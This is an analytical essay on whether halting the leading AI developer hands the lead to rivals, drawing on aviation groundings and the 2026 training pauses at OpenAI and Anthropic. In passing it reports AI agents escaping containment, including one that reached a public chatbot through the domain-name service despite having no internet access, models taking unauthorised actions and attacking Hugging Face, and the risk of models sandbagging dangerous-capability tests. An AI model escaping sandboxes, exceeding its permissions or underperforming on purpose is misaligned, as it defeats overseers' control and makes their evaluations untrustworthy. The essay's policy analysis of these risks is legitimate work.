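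News reports differ on when this pause took place. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) said on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training. But OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause that had already happened, and Kahn dates it to late July. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

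Anthropic stopped some of its training at about the same time. It had disclosed three incidents in July in which its models took unauthorised actions. It then paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of the work had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies therefore slowed down that summer. Any time OpenAI lost to Anthropic was presumably less than two weeks, although both may have lost ground to Google. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the two companies as competing to look careful while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave.

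OpenAI's second pause was closer to a single-maker halt. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

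OpenAI announced stronger security on 18 August and had another escape within five weeks. BOAC had a similar experience in 1954, when it resumed Comet flights too early. The consequences were far smaller for OpenAI, but a company that restarts before finding every serious fault risks a second halt.

### The cost that remained after OpenAI restarted

The pauses were short, but some of the new safeguards are permanent. OpenAI said that making its research systems more secure had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began using automated monitors to watch models during training and testing, and estimated that the monitors would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they were watching.

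On a fixed computing budget, that would leave a company 1/1.2, or five-sixths, of its computing power for the original work. Twelve weeks of monitoring would therefore take as much computing from that work as a two-week pause. The real loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this closely and can buy more computing power. But over a year, monitoring could easily take more computing from OpenAI's work than the pauses did.

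Rivals that adopt similar safeguards will take on a similar burden. Anthropic has built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, and by September it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Nolan. If every developer has to do the same, much of OpenAI's extra burden will not affect its market position.

OpenAI has since released its Astra models, which it was still training and testing when the first pause began. The pauses may have delayed the models, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

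### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

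Anthropic kept selling its existing models, including two released on 9 November (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But it moved more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The release pause could affect sales sooner than the pretraining delay because it applies to models Anthropic has already trained.

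Anthropic's competitors did not stop. Rojas mentions frequent updates from OpenAI and Google and suggests that slower releases from Anthropic could change the competition for business customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

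By the lead formula, a six-week delay would shorten Anthropic's lead by four weeks if smaller-scale research let it make a third of its normal progress. But RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought that OpenAI had also lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. If so, the gap between the two companies would stay roughly the same, and the gain would go to developers that had not slowed down.

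Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can see that a grounded aircraft isn't flying, but only people inside Anthropic know when it would otherwise have started its next run. The staff transfers suggest that the company did give something up, though they don't show that the pause delayed it by a full six weeks.

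### What the estimate of two or three days measures

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a much smaller figure for the effect of the delay. According to a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting research group where he works, the six-week delay would put off the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

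The estimate is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how much later Anthropic's next model will come out, how many customers the company will lose or whether a rival will overtake it. Anthropic could release its next model a month late and lose business as a result, while dangerous capabilities still arrived at almost the same time.

The figure is small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods during the delay, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find. If the two to three days were Anthropic's own loss of progress, the company would have kept up 93 to 95 per cent of its normal pace. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all", which is another reason not to use the estimate as a measure of lost lead.

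Lifland expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's promises. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and become able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new frontier model and limits the use of AI in research, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and lets research continue.

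### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange on which Anthropic trades, rose 1.45 per cent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

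Anthropic therefore beat the market by more than 14 percentage points, but this should not be credited to the delay. Early that day, when the shares were up by almost 9 per cent, 金融界 linked the rise to rumours of strong revenue in November. One analyst expected annualised revenue to have grown by about 10 per cent that month. The shares had also risen by 10.98 per cent on the previous trading day, before Amodei's announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

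Six earlier days of trading were too few for a proper event study. At most, one can conclude that any fear of losing customers to rivals was too weak to outweigh the good news about revenue. Investors may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, or that a safer company would face fewer costly accidents and less hostile regulation.

### Too early to see a lasting effect

OpenAI resumed training only nine weeks ago, and Anthropic's delay has not ended. Amodei said he would extend it if the company's progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. Even if pretraining starts then, the model will need reinforcement learning and testing before customers can use it. Anthropic will therefore not see any sales it loses because of the late model until well into 2027 or later.

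Under the five-year test, nobody could call a transfer of leadership resulting from OpenAI's second pause durable until October 2031, but useful evidence should arrive much sooner. If Anthropic releases its next model about six weeks later than its usual interval would suggest, and large customers move to a rival in the meantime, the delay will have diverted sales. If those customers return when the model is released, the effect will have been temporary. Switching AI models can be much quicker than replacing a fleet of aircraft, so customers may leave and return faster than airlines do.

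## Would halting only the leading AI developer put a rival in front?

The usual argument against halting only the leading AI developer rests on several premises. Each could be wrong, and some are much weaker for AI than they were for aircraft. The argument assumes that rivals are close behind, that customers can switch to them, and that they have the capacity to serve those customers. It also assumes that the halted developer makes no progress in the meantime and that the company that takes over is no safer. If all of this is true, the leader loses its position and the halt protects nobody.

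### How close the rivals are

Amodei wrote in the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some outsiders think Anthropic's lead is smaller than that. CA23 argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to pause for alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month.

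Estimates of the gap with China are more systematic. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives several estimates, made in July just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model.

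| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Present American lead | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures Project | Time China would need to catch up if American companies halted | About a year |
| scaling01 | How long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level, on the Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | The same, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
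| scaling01 | Time Chinese developers need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | About 9 months (6.6 to 12.5) |

The lead formula needs the last, forward-looking kind of estimate. This estimate is longer than the backward-looking gap because Moonshot needs more time than Anthropic did to gain the same number of points. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's score on the Epoch index was rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8.

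The Artificial Analysis index gives a much smaller gap. More than half of its weight is on agents and short coding tasks, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. But most customers pay for everyday usefulness, so a halted developer could lose business to a Chinese company well before it lost its technical lead.

Even the larger figures may be too low, since American companies sometimes hold back their best models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Comparisons based on launch dates leave out those six weeks.

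### What a halt of each length would cost

The next table applies the lead formula to halts of six weeks, six months and 20 months, the last being the length of the 737 MAX grounding. The halted developer is assumed to progress at a third of its normal rate. The three leads are CA23's upper limit for Anthropic, a reasonable reading of Amodei's "few months", and the forward-looking gap with China.

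| Length of halt | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | about level | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead |
| 20 months | 12 months behind | 10 months behind | 4 months behind |

A leader three months ahead could halt for four and a half months before its nearest rival caught up, or for three months if it stopped all work.

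These halts are long compared with the leads they would use up. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and six months is twice as long. The 787, by contrast, was grounded for about three months when it was more than three years ahead of the A350, so the halt could not have used up even a tenth of Boeing's lead. The Comet's halt was two to three times as long as its probable lead on Atlantic routes. The finding that halts of a few months did not transfer leadership in aviation therefore gives AI developers little reassurance.

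The lead also limits how much time a halt can buy for everyone else. If a rival reaches each level of capability L months after the leader would have, the first model at that level arrives later by

delay = the smaller of H(1 − s) and L

Suppose a leader three months ahead of its rival stops all work. A six-week halt delays the next dangerous capability by six weeks. A halt of six months or 20 months delays it by only three months, because the rival gets there first. After the third month, the leader keeps falling behind and the halt adds no further delay, unless the rival slows down too.

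The value of a lead also depends on how fast each company is moving. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A rival still moving at the old pace would need six months to cover what Anthropic now covers in three, but a rival that had sped up just as much would also need only three. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and rivals with strong models presumably get similar help.

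### Customers can leave quickly and come back

Someone who uses one chatbot can switch to another the same day, and a company that reaches several models through one piece of software may only need to change a setting. Large organisations take longer. Some federal agencies had up to six months to replace Claude after President Trump's order.

So the premise about switching is much stronger for AI than for aircraft, at least in the short run. But the same ease of switching makes the rival's gains less secure. Airbus could count on keeping an airline that had trained its crews on the A320, whereas an AI company that wins a customer during a rival's halt can lose that customer whenever someone releases a better model.

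Lasting damage would more likely come from lost revenue. A developer that loses revenue for a year may be unable to pay for its next large training run, and its investors may stop funding it, as General Motors stopped funding Cruise. A halt on training alone carries less of this risk.

### Computing power is scarce but easy to move

Airbus could not build many more aircraft when the MAX was grounded, because factories and engine suppliers take years to expand. AI companies are also limited, since they need many expensive chips to train models and run them for customers. But they can move chips from research to serving customers far faster than an aircraft maker can open an assembly line.

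A rival that takes on the halted developer's customers has less computing power left to develop its next model. Suppose it uses half of its computing power for customers and half for research. If it takes on 20 per cent more business, customers will need 60 per cent of its computing power, and research will get 40 per cent instead of 50, a cut of one fifth. The rival can buy more chips with the extra revenue, but not immediately.

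A halt only on training might instead increase the developer's sales for a few months, until rivals released clearly better models. The developer would probably use its idle research computers to run existing models for more customers, and it could cut its prices or raise its usage limits. Boeing could not have gained sales this way, because its spare factory space was useless while airlines were unable to fly the planes it built.

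Chinese companies are probably less able than American ones to take over a halted developer's customers. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and said that democracies had a substantial lead in it. A Chinese company could build a model as good as an American one and still lack the chips to serve the American model's users.

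### Research goes on with older models

The weakest of the five premises is that a halted developer makes no progress. De Havilland kept developing the Comet while it was grounded, and AI companies can usually do more because they can use their existing models to help with research.

Under Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research into more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

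The total is longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new model, but it is still fairly short because researchers spend each wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used a simpler method. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before AI escaped human control and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half of that. For a 60-day wait, Häggström's method would give 360 days, almost three times their estimate.

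Lifland used the same group's model and got similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges.

These delays seem to give the world little time to prepare, but they are large compared with the leads American companies have over one another. Suppose a developer is three months, or 91 days, ahead and adopts the 60-day wait alone. If this delays its arrival at superintelligence by 126 days, a rival that did not wait gets there 35 days before it. With the 14-day wait, the leader would still arrive 54 days ahead. This may be why Amodei adopted the 14-day wait alone and proposed 60 to 90 days for every company.

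### Followers who copy the leader

The lead formula assumes that the follower keeps its normal pace. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, because much of their progress comes from copying American work, and there would be less of it to copy. They train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. They may also steal algorithms or whole models.

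One more term allows for this:

lead after the halt = L − H(f − s)

Here f is the follower's pace during the halt as a share of its normal pace. With f = 1 this is the original formula. If f is smaller than s, the leader pulls further ahead even while halted.

The AI Futures Project's figures imply a value for f. China would normally need about six months to close a six-month gap, which is the middle of the project's range. If it would need a year without new American work to copy, it would be moving at half its normal pace, so f = 0.5. If every American company then stopped all frontier work for six months, they would still be three months ahead, whereas without the copying effect they would be level. After a 20-month halt they would be four months behind, compared with 14 without the copying effect.

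The true effect is probably smaller. scaling01 estimates that Chinese developers need almost nine months to match a leading American model even while they can copy new ones. If a halt lengthened that to a year, f would be about 0.7. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Anthropic has traced some distillation attempts to Chinese companies, and since about the autumn of 2025 Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than those of American companies. But catching up is easier than going first even for a company that copies nothing, because the leader has already shown which methods work.

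A halt also leaves existing models in place, and a follower can keep training on their outputs as long as American companies keep selling access to them. Its progress should slow most when it has nearly caught up and has little left to learn from them. So the copying argument is a better reason to think China wouldn't get far ahead of halted American companies than to think it wouldn't catch up.

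The argument also doesn't apply to a halt on one American company. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could copy OpenAI and Google instead, and Anthropic's American rivals could learn from their own frontier models. Unless the halt frightened regulators or customers into slowing everyone down, f would stay close to 1. Most of the protection comes from stopping all the companies that others copy.

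A leading developer that used a halt to secure its models might end up further ahead of China than if it had continued. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. If China could steal a new model soon after an American company finished training it, the company would lose much of its lead. Anthropic gave better protection of its models as one reason for its own delay.

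### Whether the new leader would be less careful

If the rival is just as careful as the company it overtakes, the change of leader hurts the halted company's shareholders but makes nobody less safe. In aviation there is little reason to fear that the new leader will be less careful, because the FAA and its foreign counterparts certify every maker's airliners. Boeing and Douglas also had access to the findings of the Comet inquiry when they built the 707 and the DC-8. AI companies have no common certification to pass, so safety depends much more on each company's own choices.

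Amodei argues for staying in front on the basis of what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and their other prospective employers then take more interest in the practice. Amodei says this works better for the leading company, but concedes that it also works to some extent from behind and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Drawing on the first concession, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company in second or joint first place could have the same good influence without pushing the frontier so hard.

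The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is sceptical for another reason. He is unsure whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone because it expects to be more careful than its competitors. But he writes that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force it to race.

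The events of 2026 do not settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic is more careful. OpenAI's agents made the most serious escape, but Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but says that its models plainly behave better than OpenAI's in ordinary use and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. That is a reason to prefer Anthropic in the lead, but a modest one if both companies would run into the same dangers a few months apart.

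Many Americans worry more about a Chinese developer taking the lead in AI than about a careless American one holding it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. A lead of a month or two on a test index may mean little if the other side has more chips and can use its models more widely.

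### Who would stop alone, and on what terms

Anthropic will make small slowdowns alone but wants larger ones to bind everyone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop, he says, if it came to believe otherwise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had set out the order of steps that September. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where such agreements were legally difficult. Governments would seek a wider deal with countries such as China. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing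 commercial advantage or the American lead.

Anthropic had already changed its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, in February 2026. The new version dropped a promise to stop training unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It would now delay only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition fits the arithmetic above, since a company that isn't in the lead cannot delay the frontier by stopping.

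Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the proposal because it comes from Amodei, whose company is "currently winning that AI race", and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that binds everyone equally would help preserve Anthropic's lead. But the heads of two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the proposal, so they evidently did not see it only as a way to hold them back.

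The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If halting a careful leader let a careless company take its place, OpenAI might relax its own safeguards under this clause.

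The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland writes that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an international agreement. Development would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a national halt could only be a first step. The group's larger plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence to 2040. It would also spread power over more companies and countries, so one company's loss of its lead would not necessarily be a flaw in the plan.

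Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid that. This position is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It does not depend on how far ahead a company is, because Häggström would want the company to stop even if a rival overtook it the next day.

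Others want a halt only if it is international. The blogger Scott Alexander, who coined the name SURA to argue against it, favours a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander reasons that if the world fails to agree on a pause, a good outcome depends on careful people running the leading companies, and persuading them to stop or resign would leave less careful people in charge. Mowshowitz accepts that one should prepare for a world without a pause, but thinks that reasonable calls to stop would probably help whether or not a pause is agreed. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that careful companies would then be racing to build dangerous AI first to gain time to make it safe, which in practice is the same as racing for dominance.

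*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something between these positions. One frontier company would announce that it had stopped capability research, on terms that suited its own teams, and would move the staff to alignment and products. If other companies did not follow its example, it would resume the research, which limits how far it could fall behind. The difficulty, as Irving acknowledges, is that the company would have to judge whether its pause was working using ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually act on.

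### How the design of a halt changes the result

The next table compares several halt designs when the leader is three months ahead of one rival. Each halt lasts six months, and a halted company makes no progress on its frontier models.

| Design | Leader's position afterwards | Customers who move to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops training and selling | 3 months behind | Many, almost at once |
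| One developer stops training but keeps selling | 3 months behind | Few until the rival has a clearly better model |
| One developer stops training and shares its findings | 3 months behind, or less if the rival stops to fix the same fault | Few at first |
| Each developer stops for six months on reaching the same trigger | 3 months ahead after both halts | Few |
| All developers stop at once | 3 months ahead | Hardly any |

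A common capability trigger preserves the leader's advantage if every halt lasts the same length of time. Suppose the leader reaches the trigger in January and stops until July, while a rival reaches it in April and stops until October. The two are level from April to July, but by October the leader has done three more months of work and is as far ahead as before. If each halt instead ended when someone found a remedy that everyone could use, both companies might restart in July with no gap between them. A trigger also protects the leader only from rivals that have to obey it, so an American rule would not stop a Chinese company from overtaking the leader.

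Companies would have reason to hide that they had reached the trigger. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer might train its models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, but thinks auditors with good access could probably detect this.

The AI Futures Project suggests stopping training without stopping sales by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would check how the computing power was used. Companies could still make their models cheaper to run, and might build up training data in advance. A milder version would reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for work on more capable models. A government could start by limiting all companies at once and ease the limits later.

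Rules on computing power apply equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it hard to use them to punish a company it dislikes. The group's preferred long-run system, a limit on risk, would be less even-handed. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would restrict any company above the limit. The group's example limit is about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per company per month, whereas the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a system would probably restrict the leader first, because its models are the most capable. It would also rely on the assessors' judgement, which a hostile government could influence. The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic in 2026 shows that this is a realistic worry.

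An industry-wide halt also has a weakness, because chips that companies do not use for training remain available and the supply may keep growing. If an international agreement collapsed after some years, everyone could use those chips at once and progress might be extremely fast. The leader would have kept its place, but the world would have less time to react than before.

Sharing findings can make the next leader safer, though it does not preserve the current leader's position. In aviation, published accident investigations serve this purpose. AI companies have more to lose by publishing, because a description of what went wrong in training can also reveal how the training works. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on computing power reserved for safety research, with exceptions such as code that exposes a model's design.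 It expects this to discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, since they would pay for all of it while their competitors shared the benefit.

### When it makes sense to halt only the leader

Halting one company makes most sense when only its model has the fault. Regulators grounded the 787 because of its batteries and had no reason to ground other airliners, which used different ones. A fault in an AI model may likewise come from one company's training methods. The company can then withdraw the model and offer its customers the previous one, so they lose some capability but keep the service. Boeing had no such substitute for airlines that had built their schedules around the 787.

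It can be hard to tell in the first days whether a fault is limited to one model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because others, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but milder incidents. If he was right, halting OpenAI alone would have dealt with only part of the problem.

A leader can also stop alone and stay ahead if the halt is shorter than its lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and most of the estimates above support them. A six-month halt on all American companies would probably leave them ahead of China, or roughly level on the lower estimates. The leads between American companies are much smaller. A complete six-week stop would be safe for a company with a three-month lead, but it would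 use up a one-month lead. Since nobody knows the lead exactly, a careful company would plan for the low estimate, watch what its rivals released, and decide beforehand what would make it restart.

Some faults are so serious that the company should stop even if it is certain to lose its lead. BOAC was right to ground the Comet after the second crash, even if that helped Boeing. If a developer has good evidence that its next model could escape its control, a rival three months behind will probably face the same danger soon. Stopping gives both companies and their governments up to three months to act on the warning, provided the leader tells the others what it has found.
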